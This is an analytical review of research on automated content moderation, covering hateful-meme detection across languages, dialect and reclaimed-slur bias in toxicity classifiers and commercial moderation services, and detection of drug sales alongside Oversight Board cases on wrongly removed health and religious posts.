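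Examples look more promising, at least for weak models. For each language, two native speakers agreed on one typical hateful meme and one typical harmless meme. With English prompts, these examples raised InstructBLIP's average by 0.269, but it still scored below Gemini without examples. Gemini's average rose by only 0.002 with English prompts and 0.012 with native-language prompts. The examples lowered its score by 0.093 on Italian and 0.045 on Arabic with English prompts, and by 0.094 on German with native-language prompts, though the German set again had very few memes.

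It is also unclear what the weak models learned from the examples. InstructBLIP's zero-shot score on Arabic was 0.102, slightly below the score of about 0.115 that a program would have got by flagging every meme. The examples may have taught it little about Arab culture and only shown it that "not hate" was a possible answer. Comparing local examples with examples from elsewhere could test this, but Wang and colleagues used the same local examples in every one-shot test.

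GPT-4o mini's average gain of 0.103 with native prompts comes mostly from Arabic, where its score rose by 0.400. Its false positive rate on Arabic memes fell from 57% to 10%, but the share of hateful memes it missed rose from 7% to 36%. The published rates suggest that the test had only about 28 hateful Arabic memes, so the model would have missed roughly ten instead of two. The change is much better for people who post harmless memes but worse for the people attacked in the additional hateful memes it misses.

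Kmainasi and colleagues tested how the choice of examples affects Qwen3-VL-8B, a newer open model. Its macro-F1 on Arabic memes was 0.643 with no examples. One random example lowered it to 0.547, possibly because a single example can show only one of the two labels. Five random examples gave 0.648, and five examples whose text and picture resembled the meme in question gave 0.708. All the examples were Arabic memes labelled by Arabic speakers, so local examples clearly helped only when they were also relevant to the meme.

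### Newer models and more Arabic memes

Companies have released stronger models since Wang and colleagues ran their tests. *Is AI Ready for Multimodal Hate Speech Detection?* tested models including Gemini 3 on memes from X, 4chan and Weibo, but the small Qwen3-VL-8B had the best overall score. How the researchers built the collection limits what it can show about cultural differences. Three AI models produced the first labels, and the team accepted them automatically where the models largely agreed. People reviewed the rest, and the team discarded memes that remained ambiguous. Three graduates then voted on the remaining labels. This process probably removed memes on which people from different cultures disagree. Country and platform are also hard to separate, since the hateful memes from 4chan are full of explicit slurs while those from Weibo mostly concern rivalries between nations.

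The test by Kmainasi and colleagues is more informative, though it covers only Arabic. They collected memes from Facebook, Instagram, Pinterest and X, and three trained native speakers labelled 5,000 of them. Their chance-corrected agreement was 0.91, compared with 0.68 for the original annotators of Hateful Memes. A shared language and several rounds of training on the same written rules can evidently produce very consistent labels, although speakers without that training might still dispute them.

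About a third of the 1,000 test memes were hateful. The false positive rates in this table are calculated from the published accuracy and recall.

| Model | Missed hateful memes | Wrongly flagged harmless memes | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, zero-shot | 54% | 6% | 0.711 |
| GPT-5, zero-shot | 72% | 3% | 0.628 |
| Gemini Flash, zero-shot | 90% | 1% | 0.499 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, zero-shot | 68% | 4% | 0.643 |
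| Qwen3-VL-8B, fine-tuned on these memes | 34% | 13% | 0.768 |

Without fine-tuning, the models all flagged few harmless Arabic memes but missed far too many harmful ones, as Gemini 2.5 Flash did in the earlier experiment. Fine-tuning on 3,500 local memes halved the share of harmful memes that Qwen missed but tripled its wrong flags. MARBERTv2, a much older text model trained for Arabic, used only the memes' text and scored 0.709 after fine-tuning, practically the same as Gemini 2.5 Pro.

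The smaller Google model appears as Gemini 2.5 Flash in the paper's list of tested models but as Gemini 3.5 Flash in its results. If the list is right, the same model scored 0.756 on one set of Arabic memes and 0.499 on another. That difference within one language is larger than the difference between any two languages in Gemini's zero-shot results with English prompts.

Kmainasi and colleagues also read Gemini 2.5 Pro's explanations of its mistakes. The model had usually interpreted the dialect and identified the picture correctly. It missed hateful memes because it classified sectarian, religious or misogynistic attacks as humour or satire, and it wrongly flagged crude dialect jokes that the annotators considered offensive but not hateful. Better translation would not have fixed these errors, because the model distinguished jokes from attacks differently from the annotators.

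## Tests that vary the dialect, identity or skin colour in a post

Researchers use matched tests to check whether a classifier treats groups differently. They prepare two versions of each post that mean the same but suggest different authors or targets, changing one thing at a time, and compare the classifier's decisions. Comparing error rates on Arabic and English memes can't show whether treatment differs, because the jokes, the labels and the share of hateful memes also differ between the two languages.

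The African American English sentence "She be late", for example, corresponds to "She's often late" in Standard American English, not "She's late". Suppose a classifier judges 200 harmless pairs like this. It flags both versions of 9 pairs, only the African American English version of 15, and only the Standard version of 5. Its false positive rate is therefore 12% for African American English and 7% for Standard American English. All the evidence about dialect comes from the 20 pairs in which it flags only one version. If dialect made no difference, either version would be equally likely to be the one flagged, and a split at least as uneven as 15 to 5 would occur about 4% of the time.

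Rios points out in *FuzzE* that such pairs are hard to collect. The best-known early studies mostly compared how often classifiers flagged posts people had written. Those posts are more realistic, but people who use different dialects may also discuss different topics and swear more or less often, and any of these differences can produce a gap in how often their posts are flagged.

### African American English in 2019

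In *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019) trained a simple text classifier on each of five collections of labelled tweets. They then ran the classifiers on tweets by people who mostly wrote in language typical of Black or of white Americans. They sorted these people with a program by Blodgett and colleagues that had learned from tweets' locations and census data which words are common in which neighbourhoods.

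The classifier trained on the "Davidson" collection, which the same lead author had published in 2017, labelled 17.3% of Black-aligned tweets as offensive and 4.9% as hate speech, compared with 6.5% and 1.9% of white-aligned tweets. The classifier trained on the larger "Founta" collection labelled 17.8% of Black-aligned tweets and 8.0% of white-aligned tweets as abusive. Only one of eleven such comparisons showed a significantly higher rate for white-aligned tweets, and it concerned a label that the classifier almost never used.

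Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, also measured errors against the annotators' labels. In the table, "wrongly flagged" is the share of tweets the annotators did not label offensive (or abusive) but the classifier did. "Wrongly passed" is the share of tweets the annotators labelled as something other than harmless but the classifier called harmless.

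| Training data | Error | African American English | White-aligned English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson | Wrongly flagged as offensive | 46.3% | 9.0% |
| Davidson | Wrongly passed | 1.1% | 7.9% |
| Founta | Wrongly flagged as abusive | 26.0% | 4.5% |
| Founta | Wrongly passed | 4.2% | 30.5% |

Some of the errors behind the 46.3% only confuse two kinds of harmful tweet, because tweets that annotators had labelled as hate speech also count as "not offensive" here. The figure is therefore not quite a false positive rate for harmless posts. Still, both classifiers were much more likely to flag tweets in African American English and to pass white-aligned ones. This difference does not show in overall accuracy. The Davidson classifier was correct on 94.3% of the tweets in African American English and 87.5% of the white-aligned ones, presumably because annotators had called most of the former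 offensive and the classifier had learned to do the same.

Sap and colleagues also tested the classifiers on tweets by people who had reported their race in a survey. The Davidson classifier gave tweets by African American authors an average 20.0% probability of being offensive, compared with 13.5% for tweets by white authors. Using self-reported race avoids guessing anyone's dialect, but the two groups' tweets could still differ in topic and tone. The paper opens with two pairs that come closer to a matched test. In one, Perspective API, a Google service that scored comments for toxicity, gave "I saw him yesterday" a score of 6% and "I saw his ass yesterday" 95%, although the two sentences mean the same in African American English.

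### Swearing, grammar and guessed dialects

Davidson and colleagues tested whether these classifiers react to the dialect or only to a few words. The variant of the n-word ending in "-a" appeared in 2.25% of the Black-aligned tweets but only 0.15% of the white-aligned ones, so they repeated the comparison using only tweets with that word. The Davidson classifier labelled 57.8% of the Black-aligned tweets as hate speech and 41.8% as offensive, compared with 64.5% and 34.7% of the white-aligned ones. It flagged almost every tweet in both groups, and the gap in total flags nearly disappeared, because it reacted to the word whoever used it. Classifiers trained on some other collections still showed a gap among these tweets.

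Harris, Halevy and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring the Role of Grammar and Word Choice in Bias*, trained newer classifiers on the Davidson and Founta collections. They took about 6,000 tweets in African American English that contained swear words and used software to replace those words with milder ones. The share labelled offensive fell from 96% to 64%, and the share labelled abusive fell from 68% to 51%. Grammar seemed to matter little. The Davidson classifier labelled 28.5% of all 50,000 tweets in their sample offensive, and between 25% and 29% of the tweets with each of four kinds of dialect grammar, such as "ain't" or the "be" in "She be late".

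The experiment doesn't show that swearing explains the whole gap. In a check of 50 reworded tweets, the software had removed every swear word and kept the meaning in 78%. Even if the classifier flagged all the others, it must also have flagged more than half of the successfully reworded tweets as offensive. The experiment also had no Standard English versions for comparison, so removing swear words from white users' tweets might have reduced their flags just as much. Vocabulary is also hard to separate from grammar, since "his ass" for "him" is a regular construction in the dialect. Bose, Pandey and Fund repeated the word-replacement experiment and broadly confirmed the result, but found that its size depended on how they chose the replacements.

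*A Comprehensive View of the Biases of Toxicity and Sentiment Analysis Methods* (Resende, 2024) compared utterances from Twitter, YouTube and recorded interviews, using statistical controls for grammar, types of word and overall meaning. Most of the six scoring methods still showed bias against African American English expressions. Swear words probably account for much of the gap, but not all of it.

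The dialect estimates are another weak point. *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection* (2022), a survey, calls recognising a dialect from written text "tricky and contended". In the data used by Sap and colleagues, the correlation between a tweet's estimated dialect and its author's self-reported race was only 0.21. Many African Americans use the dialect on Twitter only sometimes or not at all, and some other people imitate it. Davidson and colleagues also warn that the test can be circular. If the dialect program relies on the same words as the abuse classifier, their results will match even when neither has detected anything else about the dialect. Topics can mislead in a similar way. In *Examining Racial Bias in an Online Abuse Corpus with Structural Topic Modeling*, Davidson and Bhattacharya (2020) found that some topics in the Founta collection were strongly associated with African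 American English and more often labelled abusive.

### Matched tests of language models

Researchers can easily run a matched test thousands of times on language models. For *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, Törnberg (2026) wrote 20 short messages in both Standard and African American English, changing features such as verb forms and word endings but not the content. He asked 19 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, whether each message was toxic and whether it expressed anger, and repeated each question 50 times.

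Eighteen of the 19 models labelled the African American English versions toxic more often, and the average difference across all 19 was nine percentage points. All 19 labelled them angry more often, by 15 points on average, and this difference was statistically significant for nine models. This is stronger evidence of dialect bias than the 2019 comparisons, because topic and author can't explain the difference. But 20 pairs written by one researcher are a small sample of a dialect, and running the models on them repeatedly doesn't make the sample larger. "Is this toxic?" is also a vaguer question than whether a post breaks a written rule, and a detailed rule might narrow the gap or widen it.

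In a second experiment, Törnberg changed only a person's name. Eighteen of the 19 models rated texts with typically Black names as more aggressive, but by only about one percentage point, and the difference was significant for just one model. He suggests that developers have trained models to avoid the kinds of bias that are easiest to check, such as reacting to a name, and have given less attention to dialect. If so, a platform that tests its moderation model only with names could wrongly conclude that the model is fair.

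Kim, Choi and Kim (2026), in *Not Safe for All*, ran a much larger matched test on filters that screen requests to image generators, a task similar to screening posts. They had GPT-5.4 rewrite 2,216 harmful and 2,400 harmless requests in five dialects. NSFW-T, an open-source filter, wrongly flagged 15.6% of the harmless requests in Standard English, 32.4% in African American English and 43.8% in Chicano English. The rate for Jamaican English was lower, at about 8%. The score for a request for a photo of an unmade bed with a laptop on it rose from 0.07 to 0.69 when the wording changed to "sittin' on them wrinkled sheets".

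The same filter caught 88% of the harmful requests in African American English, compared with 72% in Standard English. Using the dialect therefore had much the same effect as lowering the filter's threshold, increasing both correct and wrong flags. OpenAI's moderation service showed a smaller difference in the opposite direction, catching 30.0% of the harmful requests in Standard English and 26.9% in African American English. This difference would not cause a platform using the service to silence speakers of the dialect more often, but it would leave them slightly less protected from threats in their own dialect.

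The filters were responding to something specific about the dialects, not just to unusual spelling. Kim and colleagues tested this by adding random typing errors to the Standard English requests until these differed from the originals as much as the dialect versions did, as measured by a text encoder. The errors did not have the same effect. The researchers also translated every dialect version back into Standard English and confirmed that the meaning had survived. This check couldn't confirm that anyone would write like the dialect versions, and GPT-5.4 may have used more dialect in a sentence than a real speaker would.

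### Reclaimed slurs

Matched tests are less reliable for slurs, because the same word can be an insult from a stranger and a friendly greeting within the group it once insulted. Changing the author while keeping the text fixed may therefore change the meaning. When it does, a classifier that does not use information about the author will treat the two posts identically and misclassify one of them.

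In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) tested nine systems on 300 posts containing the n-word, the f-word or the b-word. At least five annotators from the relevant community judged each post, assuming its author belonged to that community. A majority judged the slur to be reclaimed in about 59% of the posts. WildGuard, an open moderation model, flagged every one of these reclaimed uses. This is partly because its developers built it to check requests to chatbots, but a platform that adopted it for posts would remove all of this speech. LlamaGuard 3, Meta's open moderation model, also flagged reclaimed uses of the n-word and f-word at high rates.

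The other systems did better than WildGuard but not well. Their chance-corrected agreement with the majority vote ranged from −0.10 to 0.30 over all three slurs, where 0 is what chance would produce. For the n-word, it was negative for nearly every system. Chance and Chang conclude that the systems serve Black users worst. They may be right, but the collection's annotators barely agreed with one another about the n-word, and no system can agree closely with a majority vote that different voters might have reversed. The general-purpose models tested, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, date from 2024.

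The annotators only assumed that the author was Black, gay or a woman, so these results do not measure error rates for posts by actual members of those groups. A platform would usually have to make the same assumption, because it rarely knows who the author is.

### Five commercial services

Smaller websites often buy moderation from a large company instead of training a classifier. In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) tested five such services in 2024 with over five million text-only queries. The table shows the services' errors on three collections. Civil Comments has long reader comments, HateXplain has short posts, and ToxiGen has mostly machine-written hate that avoids slurs. The first figure is the false positive rate and the second is the share of harmful texts the service missed.

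| Service | Civil Comments | HateXplain | ToxiGen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 8% / 8% | 44% / 20% | 7% / 52% |
| Google | 58% / 2% | 77% / 4% | 39% / 36% |
| Microsoft | 20% / 28% | 61% / 10% | 16% / 64% |
| OpenAI | 17% / 26% | 41% / 9% | 6% / 33% |
| Perspective API | 3% / 21% | 42% / 21% | 1% / 75% |

(OpenAI's 33% doesn't fit its published accuracy on ToxiGen, which implies that it missed about 54%.)

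The services differ so much that whether a harmless post is flagged could depend on which one a website uses. Part of the difference comes from thresholds. Perspective API ranked ToxiGen texts fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.83, but missed three quarters of the hateful ones at the threshold used. A website could catch more of them by lowering the threshold, but Hartmann and colleagues found that most providers gave little guidance on choosing one.

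To look for bias, the researchers first compared error rates for texts about eight groups. Google's service did worst, flagging up to 99% of the harmless ToxiGen texts about some groups, including Jewish people. They then replaced a word for a minority with one for a dominant group in otherwise identical sentences. The word "gay" raised a sentence's score by 0.24 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. Words for Latino people often lowered it slightly. Overall, such words changed the scores from OpenAI's service least.

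The two methods sometimes disagreed. Google's error rates had led the researchers to expect a strong reaction to words for Muslims, but they did not find one in the matched test. They suggest that other words in those texts, such as "Islam", may have caused the errors. This is a general weakness of matched tests, which detect a reaction only to the words that someone thought to change.

Two of the researchers also read 928 wrongly flagged texts and classified them by likely cause. Depending on the service, 6–27% were neutral statements that mentioned a group, and 9–35% were factual descriptions. Dialect accounted for 1–7% and reclaimed slurs for up to 10%. These shares depend on how many such texts the collections contain, so they can't show how often the services flag someone who writes in African American English every day.

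### A thermometer labelled as a gun

AlgorithmWatch's *Unchecked use of computer vision by police carries high risks of discrimination* reports that in April 2020 Google's image-labelling service labelled a thermometer "gun" in a dark-skinned hand and "tool" in a light-skinned hand. A summary by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre gives the second label as "electronic device". Google apologised and changed the system. It said its own investigation had found objects mislabelled as firearms "across a range of skin tones".

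One pair of photographs proves only that the error can happen. Two photographs of hands may also differ in lighting, grip and angle, and a small change in any of these can change the label if the score was already close to the threshold. If the service had labelled the thermometer in the light-skinned hand a gun instead, probably nobody would have published the result. A systematic test would need hundreds of pictures of hands holding phones, tools and toys, each edited to change only the skin colour. Researchers would then count the pairs in which only one version gets the gun label. If the label appeared only with dark skin in 15 pairs and only with light skin in 5, that would be modest evidence of bias. The same method could test the effect of tattoos or hooded sweatshirts, which a model might associate with crime.

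Google's statement and AlgorithmWatch's finding can both be true, because a system may mislabel objects in hands of every colour and still do so more often when the skin is dark. Google's statement includes no error rates, so it doesn't show whether errors were more common with dark skin.

Tests of posts should vary the picture and the caption together, but Törnberg, Kim and colleagues, and Hartmann and colleagues varied only the text, and AlgorithmWatch varied only the image. Suppose researchers make four versions of the photograph of the young man with the gun-shaped object, and a multimodal classifier gives them these invented threat scores.

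| | Caption in Standard English | Caption in African American English |
|---|---|---|
| Light skin | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| Dark skin | 0.50 | 0.75 |

If the threshold for human review is 0.6, changing only the skin colour or only the caption of the first version would not produce a flag. Adding the two separate effects gives 0.55, also below the threshold, but the actual score for the combination is 0.75. Only a test with all four versions would reveal this jump. Early-fusion classifiers and vision-language models can produce such a jump, but a late-fusion classifier that averages an image score and a text score can't, because each input has the same effect whatever the other contains.

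### Remedies and missed harm

The simplest remedy is to tell annotators a post's likely dialect before they label it. Sap and colleagues tried this with 1,351 tweets. Without this information, annotators said that 42.5% of the tweets in African American English could offend someone. The figure fell to 33.1% when the instructions named the likely dialect, and to 30.1% when they asked annotators to consider the author's likely race. Three quarters of the annotators were white, and some may have been trying not to seem prejudiced. The experiment did not establish whether the tweets they no longer flagged were harmless, so it is unknown how much abuse they missed as a result.

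Annotators' own beliefs may matter too. According to *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), later research by Sap and others found that people with more racist beliefs rated African American English as more toxic and anti-Black language as less toxic. Reminding annotators about dialect might not do much to stop them underrating anti-Black language.

In *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Xia, Field and Tsvetkov (2020) used adversarial training to reduce bias against African American English. They trained a second network to predict the dialect from the classifier's internal numbers, and trained the classifier to recognise abuse while making that prediction as hard as possible. The classifier wrongly flagged far fewer posts in African American English, with little loss of overall performance. Matan Halevy and colleagues (2021) reported a similar result from combining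 a general classifier with one specialised in African American English. In both studies, the overall performance figure could hide a rise in missed abuse in African American English, just as overall accuracy can hide wrong flags on memes about one religion.

Better training data may reduce dialect bias more than a clever training method does. According to Harris and colleagues, *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection* (2021) found that common technical remedies reduced this bias less than correcting the data did. Kim and colleagues reduced the bias in their filter by training it on equal numbers of examples from each dialect. They also tried a method that concentrates on whichever group currently has the worst results, but most of the improvement came from the equal numbers.

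If a model reads a written policy, a platform can edit that policy. Chance and Chang added a sentence to the rules of ShieldGemma, Google's open moderation model, saying that reclaimed language is allowed. The average violation score fell by 0.13 for reclaimed uses and by 0.06 for derogatory ones. F1 for recognising reclaimed use rose from 0.45 to 0.64, but a program that called every slur reclaimed would score about 0.74 on these posts. The model had mostly become more lenient, including towards real insults. Longer definitions helped GPT-4o and Gemma 2 but made Llama 3 worse.

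A platform could get a similar effect by setting a higher threshold for posts in African American English. In an invented example, 10,000 such posts include 200 threats. At the ordinary threshold, the classifier catches 160 of the threats and wrongly flags 392 harmless posts. At a higher threshold, it wrongly flags only 196 harmless posts but misses 30 more threats. The platform would also have to guess the dialect of every post, which would introduce errors, and anyone who learned of the rule could write threats in the dialect to avoid being flagged.

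## Finding drug sales without removing health advice

Drug sellers have good reason to make their posts look harmless, while patients and health workers usually name drugs openly. A classifier that relies mainly on drug names and pictures of pills can therefore miss sales and flag health advice. It needs to detect offers to sell, but often neither the picture nor the text alone is enough to identify one.

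### What a picture or a caption leaves out

A photo of loose white tablets captioned "ten each, message me" is probably an offer to sell drugs, but with the caption "my pharmacist switched brands, do yours look like this?", it would be a patient's question. A classifier that sees only the image gives both posts the same label, so it must misjudge one of them. A classifier that sees only the text has the same problem if "ten each, message me" also appears under a photo of home-made candles. Emoji, prices and contact details don't prove that a post is selling drugs, since people who sell candles use them too.

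Platforms sometimes remove a picture of a medicine that comes with harmless words. Meta took down six posts by a Malaysian Facebook page and unpublished the page, according to Meta's *Medicine-Related News in Malaysia*. One post showed the weight-loss drug Wegovy with a headline about US drug prices. After the Oversight Board selected the case, Meta concluded that all six removals were wrong, because its rules allow news about prescription drugs that does not promote buying or selling them.

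A public post may contain only part of the offer. *SABIA* (2025), a study of opioid posts on Reddit, notes that dealers use coded language and memes and usually complete sales in private conversations. In those cases, a classifier that sees only public posts has to judge an invitation to get in touch.

### Facebook's whole-post system of 2019

Facebook's *How We Enforce Against Illicit Drug Sales* (2018) announced that the company's software could read text inside images, where some sellers put their contact details. But most of Facebook's classifiers still analyzed each part of a post separately. Its *Community Standards report* (2019) explains that one classifier checked the photo for nudity and another for violence, while others handled the text or the comments.

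Facebook then introduced Whole Post Integrity Embeddings, which represent the picture, text and comments of a post together. The company trained the system on dozens of kinds of violation at once, so that examples of one kind could help it recognise another. During training, it gave less weight to posts that were easy to classify and adjusted the influence of image and text according to how much the system was memorising each.

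Facebook credited such systems with increasing drug-sale removals from about 841,000 posts in the first quarter of 2019 to 4.4 million in the third. Its proactive rate, the share of removed posts that it detected before a user reported them, rose from 84.4% to 97.6%. These percentages imply that the number of posts removed after a user report fell from about 131,000 to 106,000, so software accounts for the whole increase.

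Neither the number of removals nor the proactive rate shows how many removals were correct. In an invented example, a platform removes 1,000 posts, all of them real drug sales. Its software found 900 of them and users reported the other 100 first, so the proactive rate is 90%. The platform then lowers the software's threshold for removing posts, and the software removes 1,000 harmless posts as well. Removals double and the proactive rate rises to 95%, but the platform has caught no additional drug sales and precision has fallen from 100% to 50%.

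The proactive rate doesn't measure recall either, because it leaves out sales that nobody notices. Rosen (2019), in *Community Standards Enforcement Report, November 2019 Edition*, gave a rough idea of what remained. Facebook's samples of views contained too few violations for a reliable estimate, so the company published only an upper limit, 4 in every 10,000 views, for drug and firearm sales.

Meta still reports removals, proactive rates, appeals and restored posts for drugs, but not precision. Restored posts show some of the mistaken removals, but not those that users never appealed or those where Meta wrongly rejected the appeal.

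### Identifying dealers on Instagram

Academic researchers have published more detail than companies have. *Tracking Illicit Drug Dealing and Abuse on Instagram using Multimodal Analysis* (2016) describes an early system that combined images, text, links between accounts and the timing of posts. Starting from one hashtag and 30 search results, the system automatically found two dealers.

Hu, Yin and colleagues (2021) built a much larger collection for *Identifying Illicit Drug Dealers on Instagram with Large-scale Multimodal Data Fusion*. Experts chose 200 drug-related hashtags. Software searched for posts that used them, kept those whose pictures looked drug-related, and added new hashtags from what it found. It also collected the profile text and recent pictures of people who had commented. Ten people then labelled the results, although the researchers admit that even experts can disagree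 about whether an account belongs to a dealer or a user.

The final dataset has 2,815 samples from 1,406 dealer accounts and 3,206 samples from 2,485 other accounts. Nearly two thirds of the dealer samples were comments under a post, so a classifier that checked only pictures and captions would miss them.

For each sample, the system turns the post's picture, the comment or caption, the profile text and the profile pictures into four lists of numbers, using zeros for anything missing. It then combines the lists before classifying the sample, a method called early fusion. For comparison, the researchers tried late fusion, which scores each input separately and then combines the four scores with equal weight.

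| Input | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post picture | 73.6% | 66.0% | 76.4% |
| Comment or caption | 87.2% | 93.7% | 76.0% |
| Post picture and comment | 95.0% | 93.5% | 95.2% |
| Profile text and pictures | 91.3% | 88.2% | 92.6% |
| All four, late fusion | 94.5% | 96.9% | 90.3% |
| All four, early fusion | 95.6% | 96.4% | 93.4% |

Combining images and text clearly worked better than using either alone, which was not true of the Chicago classifier. Hu and colleagues suggest that dealers and ordinary users post similar pictures of drugs, but that dealers' text is more likely to include contact details, payment methods or delivery areas. Adding the profile to the post improved the result by only 0.6 points, which could be due to chance with about 1,800 test samples.

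The scores may be too high. The dealer accounts contributed two samples each on average, and the researchers describe only a split of 70% for training and 30% for testing. Unless they put all of an account's samples in the same set, as the Chicago researchers did, the classifier could have recognised some dealers it had seen in training.

The share of dealers matters even more. Dealers supplied 47% of the samples, more than a thousand times Facebook's estimate that drug and firearm sales made up at most 0.04% of views. The comparison is rough because accounts and views are different measures. The published scores imply a false positive rate of about 3%. If 400 of every million accounts belonged to dealers, the system would catch about 373 of them and wrongly flag about 30,500 other accounts, for a precision of roughly 1%.

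This estimate, like the similar one for Hateful Memes, is too pessimistic, because the test drew its harmless accounts from a search for drug-related posts. Hu and colleagues also tried up to eight harmless samples per dealer sample and saw little change, but they acknowledge that a realistic ratio would be far higher.

### Coded words and newer models

A list of known drug words soon goes out of date because sellers invent new ones. *Covering Cracks in Content Moderation* (2025) presents JEDIS, a detector meant to handle previously unseen terms. It uses delexicalisation, which means hiding the word in question and relying on the words around it. In "two left, cash only, pick up tonight", the missing word evidently refers to something for sale, but it could be concert tickets, so a picture would still help. *Keyword-Oriented Multimodal Modeling for Euphemism Identification* (2025) uses more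 than text to try to identify what a coded word stands for.

Large language models can recognize a lot of slang, but *LLM-Empowered Class Imbalanced Graph Prompt Learning for Online Drug Trafficking Detection* (2025) argues that they are too slow and ignore relationships between users. Its system combines a language model with a network that records, for example, who follows whom and who replies to which post on Twitter. These connections may expose a seller whose posts look innocent, but they could also cast suspicion on a drug-checking service, which has followers who use drugs and mentions the same substances as dealers. *Detection of Illicit Content on Online Marketplaces using Large Language Models* (2026) applies language models to marketplaces, where offering something for sale is normal, so detection has to depend on what is being sold.

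A vision-language model seems well suited to telling a sale from a patient's question because it could process the picture, the caption and the written rule together. But it would have to work out how Meta's ban on requests for medicines relates to the exception for posts about their cost, availability or effects in a medical context. Working out how rules relate to one another was the hardest task for models in *RuleSafe-VL*. Meta said in March 2026 that its newer AI systems are better at interpreting code words and emoji, but it gave no results for drug sales and listed coded language as a continuing challenge.

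### A correct score and two mistaken reviewers

In June 2021, a member of a private Facebook group for adults with ADHD asked how to talk to a doctor about Adderall, a prescription stimulant that had helped them before. The user was afraid of seeming to want the drug for misuse. Meta's classifier gave the text-only post a low score, and the post stayed online.

Almost two months later, the post turned up in a random sample that Meta was using to train the classifier. According to the Oversight Board's *Asking for Adderall®*, a reviewer labelled the post as a violation, Meta removed it, and a second human review upheld the removal on appeal. Once the Board took up the case, Meta conceded that the classifier had been right and the human reviews wrong.

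The removal, together with earlier strikes, led to a 30-day restriction on the user's account, and the full 30 days passed before Meta restored the post. Meta handled appeals in the order they arrived, so this user got no priority. The Board recommended that Meta consider prioritizing appeals where an account restriction is at stake.

The wrong label could also have affected other patients, because Meta had collected it to train the classifier. Meta corrected the label after the appeal to the Board. The Board asked Meta to check regularly how accurately its reviewers apply the drug rules and to publish the results.

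Meta's rules are part of the difficulty. They treat Adderall as a "pharmaceutical" drug when people take it as intended and as a "non-medical" drug when they take it to get high. Each category has different restrictions, and Meta had not published the definitions. A reviewer or classifier therefore has to guess the author's purpose to apply the right rule.

### A rule against praising ayahuasca

A month after the Adderall post, a spiritual school in Brazil posted a photo on Instagram of a dark brown liquid in a jar and two bottles. The Portuguese text identified it as ayahuasca, a psychoactive plant brew that Indigenous and religious groups in South America use in ceremonies. The text called the brew a remedy and ended by thanking the "Queen of the Forest", a name for the Virgin Mary in these traditions.

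According to the Oversight Board's *Ayahuasca brew*, Meta's software sent the post for review because it was trending, with about 4,000 views, and not because of its picture or text. A moderator removed the post, and another human review upheld the removal. The software therefore never made a wrong judgement about the content.

The moderators arguably applied the rules correctly. Facebook's rules, which Meta also applied to Instagram, banned speaking positively about non-medical drugs, and the Board agreed that the post did so. A perfectly accurate classifier trained on that rule would have flagged it. The Board still ordered Meta to restore the post. Instagram's own guidelines had mentioned only buying and selling, and the Board saw no close connection between this religious text and any harm. Meta had also told the user that it removed the post "for sale of illegal or regulated goods",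 although the school had offered nothing for sale.

The Board recommended an exception for traditional and religious uses, but its members disagreed about whether anyone could enforce one. Some thought that users would exploit a broad exception and that judging posts case by case would cause too much uncertainty. A minority wanted to allow all positive statements about drugs with a recognised traditional use, partly because moderators could then consult a list. A list would also be easier for software to apply, since it can easily recognise the word "ayahuasca" but would need knowledge of the tradition to recognise a prayer.

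Meta changed the rule in 2023. Its *Enabling Discourse on Substance Use in Traditional or Religious Contexts* reports that the Board found 10.8% more Facebook posts mentioning ayahuasca that year than in 2021, and that about 5% of them described an experience with it positively. Growing public interest in psychedelics could also explain the increase, and the figure doesn't show whether wrongful removals became rarer.

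### What the rules forbid outright

Chicago residents and social work students interpret pictures of joints differently, and platforms differ in how much discussion of drugs they permit. *Which social media platforms facilitate monitoring the opioid crisis?* compares the written rules of eleven platforms. All of them ban drug sales and allow discussion of recovery, research and policy, but their rules on recreational use differ.

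| Platform | Discussing one's own recreational opioid use | Discussing such use positively |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook, Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok | Banned | Banned |
| YouTube | Allowed, but not showing it | Banned |
| Reddit | Allowed in certain groups | Allowed in certain groups |
| X, Tumblr, Bluelight, Drugs-forum | Allowed | Allowed |

Instagram may be correctly applying a strict rule if it removes a post in which someone describes how they avoided an overdose but does not mention treatment. Gomes and Sultan (2024), in *Problematizing content moderation by social media platforms*, argue that such rules favour messages about abstinence and recovery over harm reduction (advice that makes drug use less dangerous). A more accurate classifier would enforce this preference more consistently.

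Licensed cannabis businesses face a similar problem. Meta doesn't allow individuals, manufacturers or retailers to sell marijuana on Facebook or Instagram, even where local law allows it. A licensed shop therefore breaks the rule if it advertises its prices, but not if it only explains the law or gives health information. In Students for Sensible Drug Policy's *Facebook And Instagram Seem To Have Stopped Censoring Search Results*, the group's director welcomed Meta's apparent decision to stop restricting searches for "marijuana" and "cannabis", but said the company was still shutting out businesses that obeyed local law. She didn't separate adverts from other posts, so her complaint doesn't show how many of these removals were mistakes.

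### Removed warnings and medical information

Health groups' complaints are more detailed. AIVL, an Australian organisation that represents people who use drugs, says in *Pill Testing Groups Silenced by Meta and TikTok* (2026) that Meta removed a warning about strong MDMA and nitazenes three days before a Canberra music festival, and that an appeal failed. Nitazenes are synthetic opioids that can be more potent than fentanyl. In New Zealand, the drug-checking service KnowYourStuffNZ repeatedly lost its Facebook page, and its communications lead lost her personal account, although drug checking is legal there, as Scoop's *KnowYourStuffNZ Calls For Action After Staff Member's Personal Facebook Account Deleted* points out.

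AIVL blames automated moderation. Its director of operations said in Sydney Criminal Lawyers' *Social Media Giants are Deleting Lifesaving Drug Warnings* that the posts get flagged because they contain drug names. This is plausible, but outsiders can't see the scores or who handled the appeals, and a reviewer may have made the mistake, as in the Adderall case. Some of the removed posts also advised people to take a smaller dose if they could not have their drugs tested. Meta's rules in 2021 banned instructions for using non-medical drugs, and read literally, that ban would cover even this advice. The warning about nitazenes is much harder to interpret as promotion.

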